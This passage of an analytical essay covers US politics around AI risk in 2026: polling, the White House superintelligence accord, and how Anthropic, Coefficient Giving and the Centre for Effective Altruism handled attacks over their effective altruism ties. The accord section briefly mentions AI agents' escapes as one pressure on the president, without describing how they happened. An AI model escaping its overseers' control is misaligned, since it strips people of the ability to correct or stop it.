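That had not happened by the autumn of 2026, at least among voters. Six in ten Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk of destruction, and 44% of them wanted to pause AI development, while only 31% of all Americans wanted to continue it. Before the campaign, the Annenberg Public Policy Center had found that majorities across the political spectrum said the government had done too little about AI. In October, after weeks of attacks, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay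 and Sanders, 2026) still described concern about AI's speed as bipartisan. Sixty-four percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it.

The polls behind these figures vary in quality. Roser leaves out surveys of online panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly biased, and YouGov uses such a panel. Quinnipiac, which calls randomly chosen phone numbers, found at least as much worry.

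None of these results measures what people think of effective altruism, and very few Americans knew what it was in 2023. A week of hostile posts from the president's officials may have made the movement better known and less popular, or perhaps more popular among people who dislike Trump. Nobody can say whether the campaign damaged its stated target without a poll that asks people who really do know of the movement for their opinion of it.

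Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who had issued the most prominent warnings that month, yet 73% shared their concern. In Politico's poll, about half thought the leaders sincerely believed their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Most people's concern apparently did not come from trust in Amodei or Altman, so an attack on either man's character could not easily reassure them.

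### From slogans to an accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after he called the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They face a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards on internal controls. The six are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and, despite the adviser's memo, Anthropic.

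The accord's title is a poor guide to its contents because the administration uses "superintelligence", the term Bostrom's book made famous, to mean AI in general. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to do the same, without changing the legal definition of AI. The accord is stronger evidence of uptake of AI risk ideas if the auditors have to examine whether a model could escape human control than if they mainly check passwords and paperwork.

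Companies can also leave a voluntary accord. The 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required outside audits by law, and the public still seems to want something closer to that. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans would rather slow AI down than stop it.

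The attack on effective altruism might have helped make the commitments voluntary. If officials believed regulation was a fringe movement's project, a deal between the president and the companies would have seemed a better response to public worry than a law the movement's allies had helped write. The memo reached the White House in the week before the signing, which fits this explanation.

But this administration had preferred light rules ever since Trump revoked Biden's executive order in his first month back in office, so a voluntary accord would have been predictable even without the campaign against effective altruism. It is harder to explain from that record why there was an accord at all. The campaign gave Trump no reason to be seen doing something, but the agents' escapes, the executives' appeals and an approaching election all did.

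The attacks could still have mattered in Congress. Lieu's and Obernolte's bills both had Republican support when they appeared in July, and Curi and Caputo still called AI safety a bipartisan concern on 24 September, in the same article that revealed the memo. A Republican considering a vote for such a bill now has to weigh the president's view of it and the $100 million ready to be spent on elections. Either could change a vote without changing anyone's opinion of effective altruism. To separate these pressures, researchers could track the bills' Republican supporters and record who withdraws, when, and what reason they give. Nobody seems to have published such a record.

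The accord also leaves the companies to hire their own auditors. People who already distrust AI executives may doubt the results, as many at MIT doubted the law firm that MIT paid.

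## How AI safety organisations have tried to protect themselves, 2022 to 2026

In September 2026 Trump's allies attacked effective altruism as if it were one organisation with one plan. The groups they had in mind had disagreed about how to handle their ties to the movement since FTX collapsed almost four years earlier. Anthropic's leaders played those ties down. The largest funder of AI safety changed its name, and its main donor stopped funding some of the movement's oddest causes. The Centre for Effective Altruism decided to explain itself. The attacks are only a rough test of how well these strategies protected the groups, because an administration that wanted an enemy before an election would probably have found one whatever the groups had done.

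### Checks on donors

The collapse of FTX gave charities good reason to scrutinise their donors and themselves more closely. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that paid $26.8 million to the FTX estate, began turning its projects into independent organisations so that legal trouble at one would no longer threaten the others. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, Zachary Robinson publicly reviewed what the group had learned, which few institutions in the movement had done.

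The British charity had also begun to ask new trustees about conflicts of interest shortly before FTX collapsed. Earlier disclosure would have recorded two trustees' ties to FTX, but it would not have revealed that Bankman-Fried was taking customers' money, which FTX's investors also missed.

Effective altruists have discussed going further and auditing big donors. *Works in Progress*, an essay on the movement's mistakes, covers Bankman-Fried in a section on excessive confidence. One reader objected on the movement's forum that the community's "infrastructure, and processes" had failed too. The reply was that there was not much to say about that, and it linked to an older discussion about whether to audit Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz would be easy to audit because his fortune comes mostly from Facebook, a listed company with audited accounts. A charity cannot force a private exchange in the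 Bahamas to open its books, but it could have asked the people who quit Alameda in 2018 what they thought of Bankman-Fried.

These reforms gave opponents nothing new to attack in 2026, but opponents could still point to the old scandal. The memo that circulated in the White House mentioned Bankman-Fried by name.

### Good Ventures leaves some causes

In 2024 Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund Open Philanthropy, decided to stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. Open Philanthropy announced this on the effective altruism forum and apologised to the grantees for the surprise. It cited research on "digital minds", which asks whether AI systems could matter morally, as an example of work that its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Forum members named work on wild animals and invertebrates, including farmed shrimp,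 as other examples.

The official reason was that the foundation's leaders had limited time and wanted to concentrate on work they believed in. Moskovitz was franker in the comments, where he said it was basically right that he and Tuna had strong opinions about grants that might hurt their reputation or that seemed "weird". He thought such grants also hurt the movement. Digital minds research, for example, in his view encouraged people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious, as in the Terminator films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways.

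He later qualified that answer, and he disliked the word "PR". He wanted other donors to help choose and defend grants as well as pay for them. He also said he was anxious about retribution for his political spending. He hadn't been persuaded that insects deserved the money more than chickens, cows or pigs.

Moskovitz also worried about the rationalist community. He blamed its "decoupling norms", the habit of judging a claim apart from its associations, for allowing things he objected to. He wrote that he could not choose the movement's norms, but "I can control whether I fuel it".

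Lightcone was one of the grantees affected. According to its head, Oliver Habryka, Open Philanthropy had already stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except LessWrong. Lightspeed Grants, a scheme to bring more large donors into the field, was among the projects that lost funding. Moskovitz said he regretted the time lost and accepted much of the responsibility.

In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that by early 2024 a grant had to be *obviously* low in reputational risk. He said Open Philanthropy's staff did not talk to Good Ventures enough to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned listeners that the episode was one-sided, but Moskovitz accepted on the forum that his decisions had had a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended. When a funder has this much of the market, grantees will guess at what might embarrass him and avoid it, even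 if he never asks them to be quiet.

The withdrawal gave little protection against the attacks of 2026. The memo accused effective altruists of putting shrimp and "possible machine minds" ahead of Americans, more than two years after Good Ventures had backed away from both. Its author was attacking the whole movement, so it didn't matter which foundation funded this work. Good Ventures had also partly reversed its position in October 2025, when it became open again to funding digital minds research and a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. Funding right-of-centre work might be a better defence against a Republican administration, since it could win the field some Republican allies.

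### Anthropic plays down its ties

Anthropic sells to governments and large companies, so a political label could harm it more than it would harm a research charity. In 2025 Wired asked its leaders about effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the president, replied, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said the movement was not a theme there. Curi and Caputo note that Dario Amodei has also told interviewers he isn't a member.

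Anyone could compare these statements with the public record.

| What they said | What was already public |
|---|---|
| Dario Amodei: he is not a member | He was the 43rd person to sign the pledge that started the movement, and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Daniela Amodei: she is "not the expert" on the movement, and its name is a bit outdated | Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy |
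| Askell: it is not a theme of the organisation | Many early and senior staff identified as effective altruists or had worked for the movement's organisations, and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of the body that helps oversee Anthropic |

Karnofsky had also joined Anthropic that January to work on its policy for managing the risks of powerful models. The company did not announce the hire, but Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported it a month later in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*, after he had updated his LinkedIn profile. They added that he and Dario Amodei had once been roommates.

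None of this proves that anyone lied, since people can agree with a movement, marry into it and take its money without joining it. But the Wired answers misleadingly suggested that Anthropic had little to do with effective altruism. Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists. One wrote on their forum that it was dishonest to suggest that there weren't strong ties, and that they trusted Anthropic less to be honest when the stakes were higher. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement agreed that the quotes were misleading on their own, but sympathised with anyone facing a journalist looking for a damning quote.

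If a company denies a tie and others can disprove the denial, opponents can attack both the tie and the denial. Suppose a company loses an amount *a* of goodwill by admitting a tie, and loses *a* plus an extra amount *d* for looking evasive if it is caught denying it. If the chance of exposure is *p*, the expected loss from denial is *p*(*a* + *d*), which is smaller than the loss from admission only if *p* is less than *a*/(*a* + *d*). When *a* and *d* are equal, denial is the better choice only if the company has a better than even chance of getting away with it. Anthropic had almost no chance, because the evidence was on public websites.

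The extra damage from evasiveness is also likely to be high for a company in Anthropic's position, because it asks officials to believe its reports about the dangers of its own models, and they cannot check much of what it reports. Although a founder's old pledge to give to charity is no reason to doubt those reports, evasiveness about the pledge is a small one, because it concerns how the company talks when the truth is awkward.

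The denials did not keep Anthropic out of the September attacks. The memo named both Amodeis as builders of the movement. Torres (2026), writing from the other political direction, said in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that Anthropic "is basically an EA organization". Reporters who mentioned the denials, such as Scribner, also reported the company's ties to the movement. An open admission might have done no better, since the memo's author could have quoted it. But Daniela Amodei has since given an answer that is much harder to attack, because it concedes the overlap and so leaves nothing to expose. She compared herself to someone who shares some of a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

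Anthropic also tried stressing what it had in common with its critics. In October 2025, Amodei responded to a run of hostile claims with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He listed areas of agreement with the Trump administration, including a two-year, $200 million deal with the Department of War, and said the company had hired Republicans as well as Democrats. He did not mention effective altruism. Four months later, the department was calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a dispute that a list of shared goals was very unlikely to settle.

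Securities law then required more candour than a press interview does. Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that people inside the company shared this concern. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it also listed Amodei's reputation as a risk to the business. Compared with other companies' prospectuses, Nolan thought, the disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged the prospectus against how dangerous he thinks AI is, and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger and trying to sound like a normal company.

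### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its official account, *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), gives several reasons, none of them about effective altruism. The organisation had worked almost entirely for Good Ventures for most of its history and now wanted to attract other donors, many of whom assumed that it and Good Ventures were the same. People also confused it with better-known organisations. The word "open" had referred partly to publishing notes on nearly every conversation with an expert, which became unmanageable as the organisation grew.

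Open Philanthropy's leaders debated changing its name in February 2025 and hired a naming agency, but were ready to keep the old name if they found nothing better. The debate came before David Sacks's attacks that October, so they were not reacting to him. They may still have been glad to drop a name that Politico had made notorious in Washington, though there is no direct evidence of that. The main announcement, titled *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, made the connection between the two names explicit (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

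If anyone hoped the new name would end the old association, it didn't. Ten months later, Scribner introduced the funder as "an EA-linked organization" and gave both names. InfluenceWatch, which profiles political donors, included both names in the same history. Supporters kept the link too. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, counts Coefficient Giving's early funding of the campaign to build more housing among the movement's achievements.

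Critics can use a change of name as evidence of concealment. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* notes that many effective altruists renounced the label after the scandals, but "the ideas endure", and puts the 2025 spending of six grantmakers aligned with the movement at $1.25 billion. Lionel Penrose's renamed genetics journal kept its new title because the research had changed before the name did. Coefficient Giving, by contrast, promised that its mission and principles would stay the same, which reassured grantees but also gave reporters no reason to stop using the old description.

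### More donors, and who they are

The new name was part of a larger plan to reduce the field's dependence on one fortune. In 2024 Open Philanthropy had acknowledged that relying so heavily on a single funder was a structural risk, especially for work on global catastrophes. Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared, the field seemed to be finally gaining a range of donors. After FTX collapsed, he wrote, the line "Tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true.

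Coefficient Giving has since had some success at bringing in other donors. Its fund to reduce lead poisoning raised over $125 million from a dozen partners, and another for economic growth passed $120 million. On 18 September 2026, in the same week as the administration's attacks, Coefficient Giving (2026) launched a $165 million fund to help poorer countries cope with cuts to health aid. Good Ventures, another foundation and a private donor paid for it. All three funds are for health or growth, but AI safety has a greater need for a wider range of donors because opponents attack its donors' motives.

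New funding for AI safety may well come from Anthropic. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could be worth billions of dollars once the company goes public. The field would then depend less on Moskovitz and more on people who got rich from a company it is supposed to watch. One effective altruist warned on the forum that this reverses the burden of proof. A policymaker could reasonably ask whether groups with Anthropic donors go easy on Anthropic, treat OpenAI more harshly or propose rules that suit Anthropic, and the groups would have to show that they don't. The forum writer suggested a firewall between donors with a stake in Anthropic and the people who choose grants.

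Disclosure would help outsiders judge for themselves, but the record on it is mixed. Each of Coefficient Giving's funds now has a page that names the donors who agree to be named. Each page also has its own list of featured grants, in place of one central database, which probably makes it harder for a reporter or a Senate office to add up who received what. Secrecy over donors had already hurt MIT in the Epstein affair and made Horizon's critics more suspicious. A complete public list of donors and grants would do less harm than secrecy, although it would lose some donors who want privacy.

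Disclosure and new donors will not satisfy everyone. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, the Palantir executive Shyam Sankar (2026) complained on 14 September of "overlapping institutions and fortunes" behind the calls for caution. Critics who already see a network will take a move from one funder to six as a sign that it has grown.

### Moving the work into public institutions

Governments have taken over some of the field's technical work, mostly for their own reasons. Since 2023 Britain and the United States have run public institutes that test advanced models, and Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report. Taxpayers pay the institutes' staff, who answer to a minister, so an official reading their test results doesn't need to know Moskovitz's views on other causes, such as shrimp welfare.

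People who move into government can still be judged by their past associations, as Paul Christiano reportedly was at NIST. A new government can also rename or redirect an institute. Advocates who hand their work to the state accept that risk because the state has authority that charities lack.

The best-known attacks of September 2026 named a movement, its donors and Anthropic, but not the International AI Safety Report. This could mean that public institutions protect AI risk ideas from such attacks, or that Trump's allies thought a long technical report made a dull target.

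### The Centre for Effective Altruism explains itself

The Centre for Effective Altruism could hardly deny its connection to the movement it is named after. Robinson, who now runs it, told the news agency AFP in November 2026 that he saw the scrutiny as a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now" (eNCA, *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He thought the movement's ideas were just strange enough that people could sincerely misunderstand them, and that it could better explain how it handles hard trade-offs. He also pointed out that, for many years, global health had received far more of the movement's money than AI had.

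Robinson said the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, and cited attendance at its October conference in New York. He has an interest in thinking so, and people who attend these conferences already like effective altruism. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, by the philosopher Peter Singer (2026), cites The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with the movement's tenets support it. If that claim relies on self-reported familiarity, it is as unreliable as YouGov's similar finding in 2023.

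Openness makes recruitment harder. One person who hires for the movement wrote that a fair number of candidates for leadership jobs had turned him down because they did not want forum members picking over their private lives. Openness would also have to cover awkward facts about the leaders, such as Robinson's position in 2025 as the trustee who connected the Centre for Effective Altruism with Anthropic.

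A good defence of effective altruism may also fail to support warnings about AI, or even undermine them. Olvera, a former diplomat, wrote in October that much of the movement was staying silent under attack. She defended it by listing its work on malaria, lead paint and pesticides, and described people who think AI is more likely than not to kill everyone as a loud minority. After many conversations, she believes that more of them see a real but smaller chance and "convey certainty to spur action". If she is right, they too have not been candid, and exaggerating a danger is worse than playing down a friendship because officials need to know how large the danger is. But her evidence comes from private conversations that readers can't check.

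Many people in AI safety are drifting away from effective altruism. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written from inside the movement, warns of a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now describe themselves only as working on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* proposes instead that the movement take on the whole transition to advanced AI, including neglected problems such as AI persuasion and concentrated power. Olvera thinks that AI safety is becoming a separate movement in practice, with its own training programmes and recruits who care about AI but have no interest in effective altruism. This separation would probably protect the ideas better than a new name would, because recruits who were never effective altruists have no past affiliation to deny. But it will take years, and much of the money still comes from the same people.

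### The case for leaders from outside

Some people who take AI risk seriously think effective altruism should not lead efforts to reduce it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers on 19 November 2026, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism is too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let machines inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Two months earlier, in the same magazine, Dan Hendrycks's *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) attacked utilitarians at AI companies who imagine a universe full of blissful machines and might risk human extinction to create it.

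Trump's allies think effective altruists want to hold the industry back, while Williams thinks they are too compromised to do so. The founders' pledges, Karnofsky's job and Robinson's trusteeship make the charge of closeness easy to support. Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic won't slow down alone and that its business plan depends on AI systems improving their successors. But much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists, and Evan Hubinger's public warning in September shows that working at Anthropic doesn't always keep people silent.

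Effective altruists can reply that they built the field when hardly anyone else cared. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher at the New York conference, first found the focus on AI off-putting but now thinks he was totally wrong. He told AFP that without "those pioneers" nobody would take the issue very seriously today. He exaggerates, since Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell were warning the public in 2014, but the movement did pay for most of the early full-time work. Its members deserve credit for that, though it doesn't answer the worry that they now have a financial stake in the industry and may be the wrong people to negotiate with companies their friends own.

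Gaining independence is also harder than finding new leaders. The scientists who came forward in 2023 persuaded officials partly because they had reached their views independently. A new leader who relies on the old network for research, staff and grants would be independent only in appearance, and a reporter like the Stanford Review's would quickly trace the links. Hendrycks, for example, criticises the utilitarians at AI companies, but Open Philanthropy and FTX both funded his Center for AI Safety.

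### Testing the messengers

All these groups are guessing about their audiences, because very few published studies compare messengers on AI risk. Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines people read about AI, but not who was speaking. The study of the climate researcher with the big house varied the messenger's conduct, but high energy use at home is quite different from a tie to a disgraced donor.

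A useful survey experiment would compare speakers such as an eminent scientist, the head of an AI company, a Republican senator and a researcher funded by Coefficient Giving, and tell half of each speaker's audience about that speaker's ties to effective altruism. To test Anthropic's approach, some participants could read a denial of these ties and then the evidence against it, while others read an admission.

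Such a test would need about 12,000 people. If about 60% of a group accept the warning, researchers need roughly 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, and testing four messengers with and without the disclosure takes eight groups. A polling company can recruit that many members of the public, but not that many legislative staff. With 150 staff in each group, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more, so it could miss an effect large enough to matter in a close committee vote.
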